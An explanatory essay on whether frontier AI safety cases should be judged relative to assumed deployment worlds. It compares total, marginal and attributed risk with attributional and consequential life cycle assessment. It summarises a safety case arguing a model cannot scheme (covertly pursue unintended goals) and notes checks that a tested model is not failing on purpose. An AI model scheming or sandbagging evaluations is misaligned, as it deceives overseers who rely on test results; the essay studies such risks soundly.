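# Should AI safety cases be judged conditionally on deployment world scenarios?

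## What a safety case claims and what a deployment world is

A safety case is an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, petrochemical installations and military equipment, and in some of these industries a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence. Since 2024, AI companies, researchers and a British government institute have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Unlike a reactor, which stays on one site, a frontier model can reach millions of people who also have access to other models, and the defences and laws around it keep changing. It is an open question how much of that surrounding world a safety case has to assume before anyone can judge it.

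### Claim, argument, evidence, context and assumptions

Safety cases originated in Britain, where Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date their formal introduction in the nuclear industry to 1965. At that time, safety assurance in energy and transport mostly meant following design rules. According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against that approach because the rules did little to make a firm assess the safety of its system as a whole. With a safety case, reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

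AI researchers usually borrow their definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, the British military's safety rules for contractors. Its eighth issue, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), requires a contractor to show by structured argument and evidence that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The last few words make safety depend on the setting as well as the system. According to a note in the standard, a function that contributes to no hazard in one context can lead to hazardous behaviour when the equipment is used in a new environment. Contractors therefore have to write down the assumptions and limits on safe use, and review the case when operations turn out differently from what they assumed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guide to drawing such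 arguments as diagrams, includes an example of an assumption about surroundings, in which System A operates safely given that System B is in a certain configuration.

Buhl and colleagues sketch what each part of a safety case might look like for an AI model. The claim is that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, defined for illustration as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks a series of dangerous abilities. The evidence consists of test results, expert consultation and reports from outside testers. The context is a wide release in which anyone with a free online account can use the model, while an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. The assumptions include a margin for one year of expected improvement in the prompts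 and software that people build around the model. Once improvement uses up that margin, the developer has to write a new case. The sketch covers in detail how the model itself may change, but its sample assumptions do not mention rival models or the strength of outside defences.

### How safety cases reached frontier AI

Safety cases entered the AI industry through frontier safety frameworks, published policies in which a developer links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Companies have issued them voluntarily since 2023, and most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They go by various names, including "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy" (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The frameworks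 typically set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a model, such as filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who can access it, monitoring its use, and protecting its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft.

A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one. The company can rely on the framework's thresholds in a safety case, but Buhl and colleagues insist that it must then explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough to deploy as planned. That may be hard to do from capability alone. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk and often leave out external factors, such as the threat landscape, that can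 change how a harm occurs and how likely it is.

The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI*, which sets out a British government research programme, quotes the definition in Defence Standard 00-56 and cites two early company commitments. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its sketch of policies for a future, more dangerous class of model. One of Google DeepMind's levels of deployment safeguards was a safety case with a red team to attack it. The institute's own definition also ties safety to a setting, describing the system as safe "within a particular training or deployment context".

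Google DeepMind has since published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which six outside reviewers critiqued in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind claims that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. DeepMind supports the first premise with published literature and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on stand-in tasks.

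The reviewers praised the clear structure, but much of their difficulty was with the context. DeepMind describes the setting as "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not establish which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. They could not tell whether "internal" meant all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome, or whether "the model" included the memory, tools and filters around the language model. They also had to supply their own definition of severe harm. A model that helps a small research group needs much less assurance than one that helps run the world's most used search engine, and the reviewers could not say whether the evidence matched the stakes without knowing which they were assessing.

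Specialists in safety engineering have a broader complaint, that AI safety cases leave out much of the established method. In older industries, a safety case covers a system from design until it is scrapped. Feakins and colleagues think work on frontier AI mostly focuses on whether the developer can find problems at the moment of deployment. They compare this with aerospace, where the case for an aircraft rests on engineering decisions throughout its development, not only on test flights without a crash. A developer who writes the case once, for a single release date, also in effect assumes that the world the system is deployed in won't change after that date.

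Ziosi and colleagues report that a few AI developers have begun to use safety cases, but only for partial or specific risks. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though most practitioners believe they do.

### The deployment world

A safety case's deployment world is the set of surroundings it assumes. This includes other models, both those the model will work with and those an attacker could use instead. It also includes how many people use the model, how many of them mean harm, and how skilled and well funded they are. The model's tools and access are included because a model that can only return text poses different dangers from the same model with a web browser, a payment account or permission to change live software. Defences are the protections, beyond the developer's own safeguards, that could keep an attempt from causing harm,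 such as fast software updates or suppliers who check orders for dangerous materials. Rules determine what users may lawfully do and which safeguards other developers must keep in place.

Most of these parts have a counterpart in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which belongs to a voluntary code that companies can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its list of risk sources includes access to tools, the number of users, malicious actors' number, capacity and motivation, the vulnerability of the environment that the model may affect, and interactions with other AI systems. Companies that sign must also explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Naming these conditions partly describes the world in which the justification holds.

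The harm a model can do depends partly on the defences in the world where it is deployed. Suppose a model can read a security update for hospital software and work out how to attack machines that have not installed it yet. If a country's hospitals install updates within a day, an attacker has only a few hours and a shrinking list of targets. In a country where hospitals take three months, the same answer to the same request could close wards nationwide. Any test of the model before release would give the same score in both countries.

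Access can have just as large an effect. DeepMind's argument assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers of DeepMind's case countered with two incidents. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Privileged access to running systems and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause both, without any concealment. Both were accidents, so they do not prove that a saboteur would have got through as easily, but they do suggest that a safety case has to describe more than a model's abilities.

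### Total, marginal and attributed risk

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Fix the severity, say by considering only attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, and what remains is a probability over some period. Let H be the event that such a harm occurs within a year, and W the deployment world. The baseline is the situation without the model, or with something else in its place. Three quantities then need separate names:

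Total risk with release = P(H | release, W)

Marginal risk = P(H | release, W) − P(H | baseline, W)

Attributed risk = P(H occurs through the model | release, W)

Total risk counts the harm from every source, and it also has a value in the baseline, P(H | baseline, W). In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated one total risk, the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The forecasters also gave estimates for different sets of protective measures, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains.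 These are opinions about rare events, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they show that specialists give a different total risk when they assume a different world. The rise of 1.2 percentage points is not the marginal risk of any particular release, because the condition is that language models have these abilities, whoever built them.

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and there is no agreed baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models.

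Attributed risk counts the harmful events in which the model plays a part, including those the attackers would have caused anyway by other means. Buhl and colleagues' sample limit is on the probability that the system causes an event, and is most naturally read as a limit on attributed risk. If attackers use two models in one attack, somebody has to decide how to count it. Company and policy documents sometimes use "absolute risk" to mean total risk and sometimes to mean attributed risk. When Ziosi and colleagues worry about absolute risk rising across the ecosystem, they mean total risk.

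Simple arithmetic connects the quantities:

Marginal risk = attributed risk − risk that the release diverts from other routes

If every attacker who uses the new model would have failed without it, the release diverts nothing, and marginal risk equals attributed risk. Marginal risk is zero if all of them would have succeeded with another tool, no matter how many attacks use the model. The diverted amount can also be negative, for instance when people learn a method from the release and carry it out with other tools.

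### One model in three worlds

The following invented figures give the yearly probability of one severe misuse event for the same model, with the same safeguards, in three deployment worlds. In World A, no comparable model exists. In World B, attackers can already download an equally capable open-weight model with no protections. Its parameters are public, so nobody can undo its release. In World C, outside defences are strong.

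| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk without release | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| Total risk with release | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| Attributed risk | 0.8 points | 0.6 points | 0.06 points |
| Marginal risk | 0.8 points | 0.1 points | 0.05 points |
| Limit on total risk: 0.5% | reject | reject | allow |
| Limit on attributed risk: 0.5 points | reject | reject | allow |
| Limit on marginal risk: 0.2 points | reject | allow | allow |

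In World A, the model opens a new route to harm. Total risk rises from one to nine expected events per thousand years, all of the increase comes from events that involve the model, and the release exceeds every limit. In World C, total risk starts out so small that the release stays within every limit even though it doubles that risk.

The marginal and attributed limits lead to different decisions in World B. With the release, total risk is 1.1%, of which 0.6 points come through the new model and 0.5 points through everything else. Without the release, everything else came to 1.0%. The release therefore moves 0.5 points of risk from the open-weight model and other routes to the new model, and adds only 0.1 points. The marginal limit allows the release because total risk rises only slightly. The attributed limit rules it out because six events in a thousand years would happen through this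 developer's product, even though five of those six would have happened anyway.

The release also fails the total limit in World B, but this has little to do with the model. Total risk was already 1.0%, twice the limit, before the developer made a decision, and it would stay at 1.0% without the release. Applied literally, the limit would block even a harmless model. Anyone who wants to use total risk to judge a single release has to say what a developer should do when total risk is already over the limit.

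Attributed risk also depends on the surroundings. It falls from 0.8 points in World A to 0.06 in World C, even though the model is the same. A reviewer can measure abilities and safeguards by testing the model, but estimating the probability of harm also requires specifying attackers, targets and defences, either as they actually are or as a deliberately pessimistic set. A developer that doesn't know which world it is releasing the model into also needs a rule for making decisions when several worlds are possible.

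Reviewers could judge a safety case on the model alone or relative to an assumed deployment world. One position is that they should assess the model and its safeguards on their own, and hold the developer responsible for harm done through its model regardless of what others have released. Another is that they should assess the difference the release makes by comparing the world with the model to the world without it. A third is that the developer should state an operating environment, show that the risk is acceptable within it, and withdraw or rewrite the case when the environment changes. Practitioners of life cycle assessment, which calculates the environmental burdens of products, have long argued over a similar choice between attributional assessment, which assigns a product its share of existing burdens, and consequential assessment, which estimates how a decision changes total burdens.

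## The dispute over attributional and consequential life cycle assessment

A life cycle assessment covers a product from the extraction of raw materials to the disposal of waste. To assess a bicycle, a practitioner lists the processes it involves, such as mining ore, making steel, generating electricity, shipping parts and scrapping the old frame. The practitioner finds each process's emissions and resource use per unit of output, multiplies them by the amount of output the bicycle needs, and adds up the results across all the processes. Practitioners usually state the total per unit of service, such as a kilometre cycled, to compare products that do the same job.

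According to Ekvall's *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (2020), consultants, companies and public authorities have used life cycle assessment for decades, and almost from the start their results could contradict each other. Much of the disagreement came from different choices about what data to use for shared systems such as the power grid, and how to treat a process that makes several products at once. In the 1990s, researchers began to explain the conflicts by arguing that practitioners were answering two different questions. A table in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Market information in life cycle assessment* gives the attributional question as "Who shall we blame for the way things are?" and the consequential one as "What will happen if we do or don't do this?"

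### Average data and allocation

In an attributional assessment, the practitioner traces the physical chain of materials, energy and services behind a product and assigns the product its share of the chain's environmental burdens. For inputs from a large shared system, the practitioner calculates this share from average data, so a factory that uses 1% of a grid's electricity is assigned 1% of the grid's emissions.

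Even calculating an average takes some judgement. A practitioner in Sweden could use the national electricity mix, the Nordic market or the wider North European one, and Ekvall finds arguments for each. Drawing the boundary around synchronised grids splits Denmark in two, because Jutland's grid is synchronised with continental Europe and Zealand's with the rest of Scandinavia. When a contract names the power source, the practitioner can reasonably use data for that source, so a factory with a wind power contract is assigned the low emissions of wind power.

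Many processes make more than one product, so the practitioner has to divide the burdens between them, which is called allocation. Suppose a combined heat and power plant burns gas, emits 100 tonnes of CO2, and supplies 300 MWh of heat to homes and 100 MWh of electricity to the grid. If the practitioner divides the emissions by energy, the heat gets 75 tonnes and the electricity 25. If electricity sells for three times as much per MWh as heat, dividing by revenue gives each product 50 tonnes. Ekvall defends using prices because expected profit is usually why anyone runs the plant, but suggests averaging them over several years so that the results do not fluctuate with the market.

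Neither division describes anything that could happen at the plant. *Attributional & Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Schaubroeck, Schaubroeck and colleagues, 2021) points out that no decision could bring about only part of a process like this one. Burning gas for the heat also releases the emissions that the account assigns to the electricity.

### Marginal data and substitution

In a consequential assessment, the practitioner compares two plausible worlds, one with a given decision and one without it. The practitioner includes the suppliers that would change their output because of the decision, even if they sell nothing to the product's maker. For a small change in demand, the practitioner uses marginal data, which are the burdens of each additional unit of production. A large change, such as a national switch to electric cars, can alter the power system so much that the practitioner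 has to estimate the burdens of the whole change instead.

Consequential practitioners deal with joint products by substitution, which means subtracting the burdens of whatever the extra output displaces. If demand for heat drives the combined heat and power plant, a decision to supply more heat causes all 100 tonnes. The plant's 100 MWh of electricity also lets another power station run less. If that station burns gas and emits 450 kg per MWh, the practitioner subtracts 45 tonnes, which leaves 55 for the heat. If it burns coal and emits 1,000 kg per MWh, the practitioner subtracts 100 tonnes, and the heat appears to cause no emissions. If the owners instead run the plant for its electricity and throw the heat away, new demand for heat would change nothing at the plant, and the heat's burden would be close to zero.

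### The same 100 MWh under both methods

A hypothetical factory plans to use an extra 100 MWh of electricity next year. Gas plants that emit 450 kg of CO2 per MWh supply four-ninths of the power on its grid. Hydroelectric and nuclear plants with negligible emissions supply the rest, so the grid average is 200 kg per MWh.

| Method and assumption | Emissions per MWh | Emissions for 100 MWh |
|---|---|---|
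| Attributional: grid average | 200 kg | 20 tonnes |
| Consequential: a gas plant runs more | 450 kg | 45 tonnes |
| Consequential: the demand leads to new wind power | near zero | near zero |

If the hydroelectric and nuclear plants already run at full output, only the gas plants can produce more next year, and 45 tonnes is the better estimate of the change. Over a longer period, someone may build a wind farm to meet the higher demand. Ekvall thinks such effects on what gets built or closed usually matter more than the short-term ones, but they are harder to work out. If a government is expanding wind power for policy reasons, the turbines will be built with or without the factory, and its extra demand might instead keep an old coal plant open longer.

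Ekvall describes several ways to choose the marginal supplier. One is a five-step procedure in which the practitioner identifies the time horizon, the market, the trend in demand and the technologies able to respond, then picks the technology that is cheapest to expand or, if the market is shrinking fast, the one that is most expensive to keep running. A rougher method is to assume new gas plants as a first guess, then test the result with old coal and old nuclear plants as the extremes. Computer models of the energy system can trace more of the effects, but their results vary widely with assumptions about fuel prices and future policy. Ekvall concludes that nobody can know what a small change in demand does to the power system.

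Suppose the factory now signs a contract with an existing wind farm. Its attributional figure drops from 20 tonnes to nearly zero. If the wind farm would have sold all its output anyway, its former customers must buy their electricity elsewhere, so the gas plants still run more and emissions still rise by 45 tonnes.

### Whether attributional results mislead policy makers

Anyone who used the attributional figures to judge that contract would conclude that it saves 20 tonnes. Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2013) argue in *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate-Change Mitigation Benefits Misleads Policy Makers* that policy makers are led into such errors because practitioners often present attributional results as if policies based on them would deliver the calculated savings. The mistake is easy to make because most life cycle assessments are attributional, as Provost-Savard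 (2024) notes. The GHG Management Institute's *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* (2021) finds that carbon accountants often assume all methods are attributional, and so use attributional accounts to calculate how much an action reduces emissions.

The *Journal of Industrial Ecology* published comments on the paper in 2014. In *The Use of Life Cycle Assessment in the Support of Robust (Climate) Policy Making*, Brandão, Clift and colleagues defended attributional assessment for product labels and for checking compliance with regulations. In *Can the Predictions of Consequential Life Cycle Assessment Be Tested in the Real World?*, Dale and Kim doubted that economic models can accurately predict how whole systems will change. Suh and Yang made a similar argument in another journal. Hertwich also commented on the paper, in *Understanding the Climate Mitigation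 Benefits of Product Systems*.

Plevin and colleagues had never rejected attributional assessment altogether, and allowed that it might help allocate responsibility for environmental harm. They accepted that consequential estimates are uncertain, but argued that the uncertainty is useful because it shows how little anyone knows about the decision's effects. A policy maker who sees the whole range of estimates can prefer an option that does well in every plausible scenario. In *Response to "On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA"* (2014), they accused Suh and Yang of attacking a straw man, since their own original paper had already said that different consequential models can give different and equally plausible answers.

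Consequential results can be badly wrong, as the critics say, but an attributional figure still does not estimate change. In the electricity example, the consequential answer may have to be a range from nearly zero to 45 tonnes. The attributional answer of 20 tonnes looks more precise, but it would be the same whichever plant met the extra demand.

In *Consequential LCA is not scenario modelling*, Weidema (2016) argues that consequential results need not be less certain than attributional ones. Practitioners can use data from the recent past for both, recording suppliers' average behaviour for an attributional assessment and changes in their output for a consequential one. Forecasts are useful only for questions about the more distant future, where they help both methods. This is a good answer where records show how suppliers responded to similar changes before. It is weaker for unprecedented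 decisions, and Ekvall's doubts about the electricity margin suggest that records may be inconclusive even in familiar cases.

Practitioners also disagree about which method suits which purpose. Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues (2022) observe in *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment* that shoppers use environmental labels to make decisions, and some practitioners conclude that labels should be consequential. Labels also describe a product, however, which seems to suit attributional assessment. Official guidance has not settled the matter. Ekvall, Azapagic and colleagues (2016) found in *Attributional and consequential LCA in the ILCD Handbook* that a major European handbook contradicts itself. Practitioners also read the international standard for life cycle assessment in both ways, and Weidema (2018) reports in *Attributional and consequential interpretations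 of the ISO 14044* that talks on clarifying it stopped. Newer climate policies have made the question more pressing. Stathatou, Thomas and Realff (2026) argue that assessments made for American clean energy subsidies and the EU's carbon charge on imports need to account for incrementality, roughly whether a supply is additional to what would have existed anyway.

### Whether all products' burdens sum to the world total

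Defenders of attributional assessment often point out that its results add up. Under the "100% rule", attributional assessments of all the products in the world should sum to the world's total environmental burden. A government with a national carbon budget could then give each company a share and know that the shares together did not exceed the budget.

Consequential results do not add up in this way. *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* (Brander, Burritt and Christ, 2019) gives an example of a market that buys 45 units of a product from four suppliers. The suppliers sell 10, 10, 15 and 10 units, with emissions of 5, 7.5, 6 and 10 kg per unit, so total emissions are 315 kg. Only the last supplier can expand, so one more unit of demand adds 10 kg. Applying that figure to all 45 units would give a total of 450 kg, 135 kg more than the suppliers emitted.

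Finnveden and colleagues object that attributional results also fail to add up under the rule as practitioners usually state it. Assessments of diesel fuel, of a truck that runs on it, and of a waste collection service that uses the truck all include the burning of the diesel, so adding the three together counts the same exhaust three times. Mixing allocation methods causes further errors. If one practitioner divides the emissions of the heat and power plant by energy and assigns 75 tonnes to the heat, while another divides them by revenue and assigns 50 tonnes to the electricity, their results add up to 125 tonnes for a plant that emitted 100.

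Schaubroeck and colleagues keep the rule but restrict it to final products, those that people consume directly. Finnveden and colleagues reply that final products are hard to identify in practice and that most assessments cover other products. They accept that the rule can work when somebody enforces common boundaries and allocation methods, as a company might for everything it sells. An attributional method allows shares to sum to a total, but only if everyone follows the same accounting rules.

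### The baseline in land-use accounts

Attributional assessment adds up burdens that actually occur, but Soimakallio and colleagues argued in 2015 that it still needs a counterfactual, at least for land. Practitioners want to count only human impacts, they reasoned, and cannot separate these from natural ones without assuming what the land would be like without people. Brander, who had described attributional accounts as inventories of absolute, observable emissions, withdrew that description in response. Brander added that national greenhouse gas inventories contain an unstated baseline of the same kind, because they treat all emissions and absorption on unmanaged land as natural.

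The two sides still disagreed about which baseline to use. Soimakallio and colleagues preferred natural regeneration, the regrowth that would follow if people stopped using the land now. Brander preferred the state the land would be in if people had never used it. Suppose a farmer clears a hectare of old forest that has stopped absorbing extra carbon, releases 300 tonnes of CO2, and grows wheat there for 60 years. If the farmer left, the forest would grow back and absorb 10 tonnes a year for 30 years. On Brander's baseline, the wheat's footprint includes no lost absorption, because the untouched forest would not have absorbed any extra carbon. On the regeneration baseline, the footprint of each year's wheat includes 10 tonnes of lost absorption.

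Brander objected that the regeneration baseline counts the same carbon repeatedly. The first 30 harvests would be assigned 300 tonnes for the forest that failed to grow back, and the next 30 would be assigned another 300, although only one forest could have grown on the hectare. Soimakallio and colleagues answered that results need to add up only within a chosen period. Brander thought this conceded too much, because carbon accumulates in the atmosphere over long periods and a carbon budget has to add up over time as well.

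A draft update of the European Commission's method for calculating product footprints has since mentioned adding the carbon that regrowth would absorb if the land were no longer used. Lehtilä and Leinonen (2025) respond to the draft in *Carbon opportunity cost approach may result in double counting in environmental footprinting*, and they side with Brander. The current method already counts emissions from clearing land, so adding the carbon of the missing forest would count some or all of the same carbon twice. They also object that the addition would be the same for land cleared last year as for land cleared a century ago, so on its own it would not discourage deforestation, though they grant that it would reward more efficient use of land. A shopper would see the wheat's footprint as a single number, with no indication that it depended on a hypothetical forest.

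### Using the two methods together

Brander, Burritt and Christ want companies to use both methods. A company first draws up an attributional account to establish which burdens it is responsible for and to set targets for reducing them. Before it acts on a target, it makes a consequential assessment to check that the action would lower total burdens rather than move them elsewhere. This check matters for biofuel policy, for example, because growing fuel crops on existing farmland can lead other farmers to clear new land for food.

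They illustrate the proposal with a food company that buys wild fish caught by bottom trawling, which has a high environmental impact. The company includes the trawling in its account and aims to halve the impact within two years. Switching to farmed fish would cost only a little more and would cut the trawling in its account to zero. But the consequential check suggests that other food companies would buy the wild fish because it is cheaper, so the trawler would carry on as before. The company therefore keeps buying from the trawler and works with its operator to introduce less damaging fishing gear.

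The proposal responded to a 2018 paper by Weidema and others, who argued that responsible decision-makers must always answer for the consequences of their decisions and may also take responsibility for other activities in their supply chains. Brander and colleagues think responsibility for the supply chain cannot be optional. Consequential results do not sum to a total that can be compared with a carbon budget. They also do not define a manageable area of responsibility, since a company could take countless actions at any moment, including many it has never thought of, and not taking each one has consequences too. Brander and colleagues add that some responsibilities come with a role, like those of parents for their children, and exist before any particular decision. They expect most people to feel that the food company bears some responsibility for the trawling even if the trawler could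 easily find another buyer.

Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues (2019), in *Social responsibility is always consequential*, replied that none of this directly challenged their central conclusion. Their 2018 paper had called it inconsistent for a company to leave out some consequences of its own actions while including the actions of others in its supply chain. This is a real difficulty for the first step of the coupling proposal, because an attributional account can include burdens the company cannot change and omit others it could easily reduce. Brander and colleagues suggest removing the burdens the company cannot influence. They have no firm rule for a company that could do more good outside its account than inside it, but they suggest reporting the outside reductions next to the account, which would encourage the better option without requiring it.

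### What carries over to AI risk

Attributed risk corresponds to an attributional result, and marginal risk to a consequential one. In World B, where attackers could already download an equally capable model, the new model had an attributed risk of 0.6 percentage points and a marginal risk of 0.1. Both figures can be correct, just as the factory's electricity can have a share of 20 tonnes and an effect of 45. The dispute over misleading results also applies to risk, because a policy maker who read the 0.6 points as the reduction in risk from blocking the release would make the same error as one who expected the wind contract to save 20 tonnes.

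The coupling proposal could plausibly be adapted to AI as well. A regulator could use attributed risk to decide which harms a developer has to manage, then estimate a new safeguard's effect on total risk before giving the developer credit for it. If a developer tightens its filters and every attacker moves to an open-weight model with no protections, attributed risk falls but total risk does not change, which is the same result the food company would have got by switching to farmed fish.

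Attributed risk can also contain a hidden baseline. Suppose an attacker uses a model only to correct the spelling in an otherwise complete plan. The model played a part in the attack, but few people would say that the harm came about through it. If a reviewer excludes the case because the attacker would have succeeded anyway, the reviewer is relying on a counterfactual, which attribution was supposed to avoid. To avoid this, the reviewer needs to decide in advance what kind of help counts and apply that rule to every model.

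The analogy is weaker for calculating totals. A tonne of CO2 causes the same warming whatever its source, so emissions from different sources can be added together. Two models that each have an attributed risk of 0.6 points may together account for less than 1.2, because one attack can involve both. Developers' shares would sum to total AI risk only under an agreed rule for dividing such attacks.

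The effects of AI safeguards can also be harder to predict, because attackers adapt to them. When a customer switches electricity suppliers, a practitioner can often predict what happens next from the power plants' costs and spare capacity. An attacker looks for the model with the weakest safeguards and tries another when a developer blocks the first. The effect of one developer's filters therefore depends on what every other developer has released, and may change within a week. Capacity also matters less for AI models, since any number of attackers can download the same open-weight model, whereas the wind farm in the electricity example could not serve a new customer without turning an old one away.

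Catastrophic harms are also rare, which makes it hard to borrow practitioners' methods for estimating effects. Weidema's advice to use data from the recent past might work for AI-assisted fraud, which is common enough for investigators to count cases before and after a release, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks that killed 1,000 people. Life cycle assessment has a way of handling unlikely effects. Ekvall multiplies the tiny chance that the lighting in one house tips an investor into building a new power plant by the plant's large output. On average, each extra kilowatt-hour of yearly demand leads to one extra kilowatt-hour of yearly production capacity. That ratio is credible because, over time, investors build enough plants to meet the demand of millions of houses. Nobody has a similar ratio between model releases and catastrophes, so a reviewer has to rely on expert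 judgement, such as the biosecurity specialists' estimates of 0.3% and 1.5%, with little prospect of checking it against events.

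## The case for judging a model on its own

A reviewer who judges a model on its own looks at its attributed risk, the harm caused through the model, and gives the same verdict whatever other developers have released. In World B, where attackers can already download an equally capable model, this reviewer still rejects the new one. Blocking it would prevent little harm, so the reviewer needs another reason to reject it.

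### Responsibility for harm done through a model

In a forum post titled "Marginal risk is BS", the AI researcher David Scott Krueger argues that marginal risk gives companies one more excuse to keep building dangerous systems. Krueger imagines a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous for research, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. If the staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless, their own conduct is no more acceptable. Krueger grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but not for putting everyone's lives at risk.

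The example is less decisive than it looks, because leaks from the two laboratories would be separate accidents. Closing one laboratory would cut the combined monthly risk from 1.99% to 1%, so its marginal risk is almost as large as its attributed risk, and a reviewer using either measure would close it. The two measures differ substantially only when someone else would have caused the same harm. Most people would blame a shopkeeper who sold a gun to a customer who had announced a plan to commit murder, even if the shopkeeper knew that the shop next door would have sold one and the victim would have died anyway. An AI developer seldom knows what a particular user is planning, so it is more like a shopkeeper who sells guns without asking questions. That is a lesser fault, but another shop's willingness to sell doesn't excuse it either.

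Marginal reasoning also lets two developers each use the other's release to justify their own. Suppose ten attackers would succeed if they had either of two new models, but would fail if they had neither. Each developer can truthfully say that, given the other's release, its own enables no additional attacks. Both releases then pass a marginal test, and all ten attacks happen. Krueger calls this reasoning anti-cooperative, because developers should agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks.

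Krueger adds that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps. For example, a planned model might raise total risk from 0.1% to 0.9%, far over a marginal limit of 0.2 percentage points. If the developer reaches the same ability through five releases, each adding 0.16 points to the risk left by the last, every release passes. If attackers always move to the newest model, the fourth release would fail an attributed limit of 0.5 points, because attackers using it would account for 0.64 points of risk. The series would also fail a marginal limit if every release were compared with the risk before the first one.

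Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that if a company may relax its safeguards whenever its own contribution to risk is small, it has a reason to argue that the contribution is small even when it isn't.

### Fixed standards and permanent releases

Reviewers in two countries can give a model the same tasks, compare its scores and hold every developer to the same capability limit. To check a claim about marginal risk, they would also have to agree on what attackers would have done without the model. Buhl and colleagues find that specific rules have a similar advantage over safety cases, which take judgement to review. Outsiders can scrutinise clear public rules more easily, and regulators can enforce them more consistently. But Buhl and colleagues also warn that rules go out of date and give developers no reason to exceed them. A fixed capability limit has the same drawbacks.

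Verdicts that depend on rival models can go out of date too. In internal tests in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the most capable models by six to ten months, and its later cyber tests found a smaller gap. A reviewer who rejected an open-weight release because nothing comparable was available might have had to approve the same model a few months later.

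The opposite change is more dangerous. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on the grounds that a rival's online service already gives attackers the same help. Three months later, the rival improves its filters. The published model now adds far more risk than it did at release, but thousands of people have copies and the developer cannot take them back. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, conclude that a safety case for such a model needs more foresight than one for a model the developer can take offline. This argument has less force when the rival model is also open-weight, because nobody can withdraw that one either.

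### The inability argument

Developers come closest to ignoring the surrounding world when they argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument. The developer claims that the model could not cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction. If that is true, the risk from attacks that use the model (attributed risk) and the risk its release adds to the total (marginal risk) are both close to zero in Worlds A, B and C, so the reviewer does not need to know which world the model will enter.

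Goemans and colleagues outlined such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer starts by claiming that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues state this limit in words because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a probability of harm. The developer then separates conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, from novel attacks.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, and tests at least the easiest. In the worked example, a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model does not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The reasoning is that if the model cannot do this, it is unlikely to enable anything harder.

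No one can safely run this test on a real power grid, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. To set the pass mark, researchers would ideally measure how non-experts and apprentices perform with only an internet search. The developer can then give the model to human volunteers, or connect it to software tools and let it work alone. A low score counts as evidence only if the developer tried hard to get a high one. For a risk that involves sophisticated attackers, this means improving the prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little gain, and checking that the model is not failing on purpose.

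The developer cannot list tasks for attacks that nobody has thought of. For these attacks, the template relies on monitoring attackers and how the model is used, revising the safety case when something changes, and taking the model offline in an emergency. This part of the argument depends on the world after release. It also fails for open-weight models, which the developer cannot withdraw, and Goemans and colleagues admit that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw other models.

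The inference from easy attacks to hard ones may also fail, because a model might be useless to a novice, who cannot tell good advice from bad, and still save an expert weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues call for future research on models that make attacks larger or more frequent, or that act without a human attacker.

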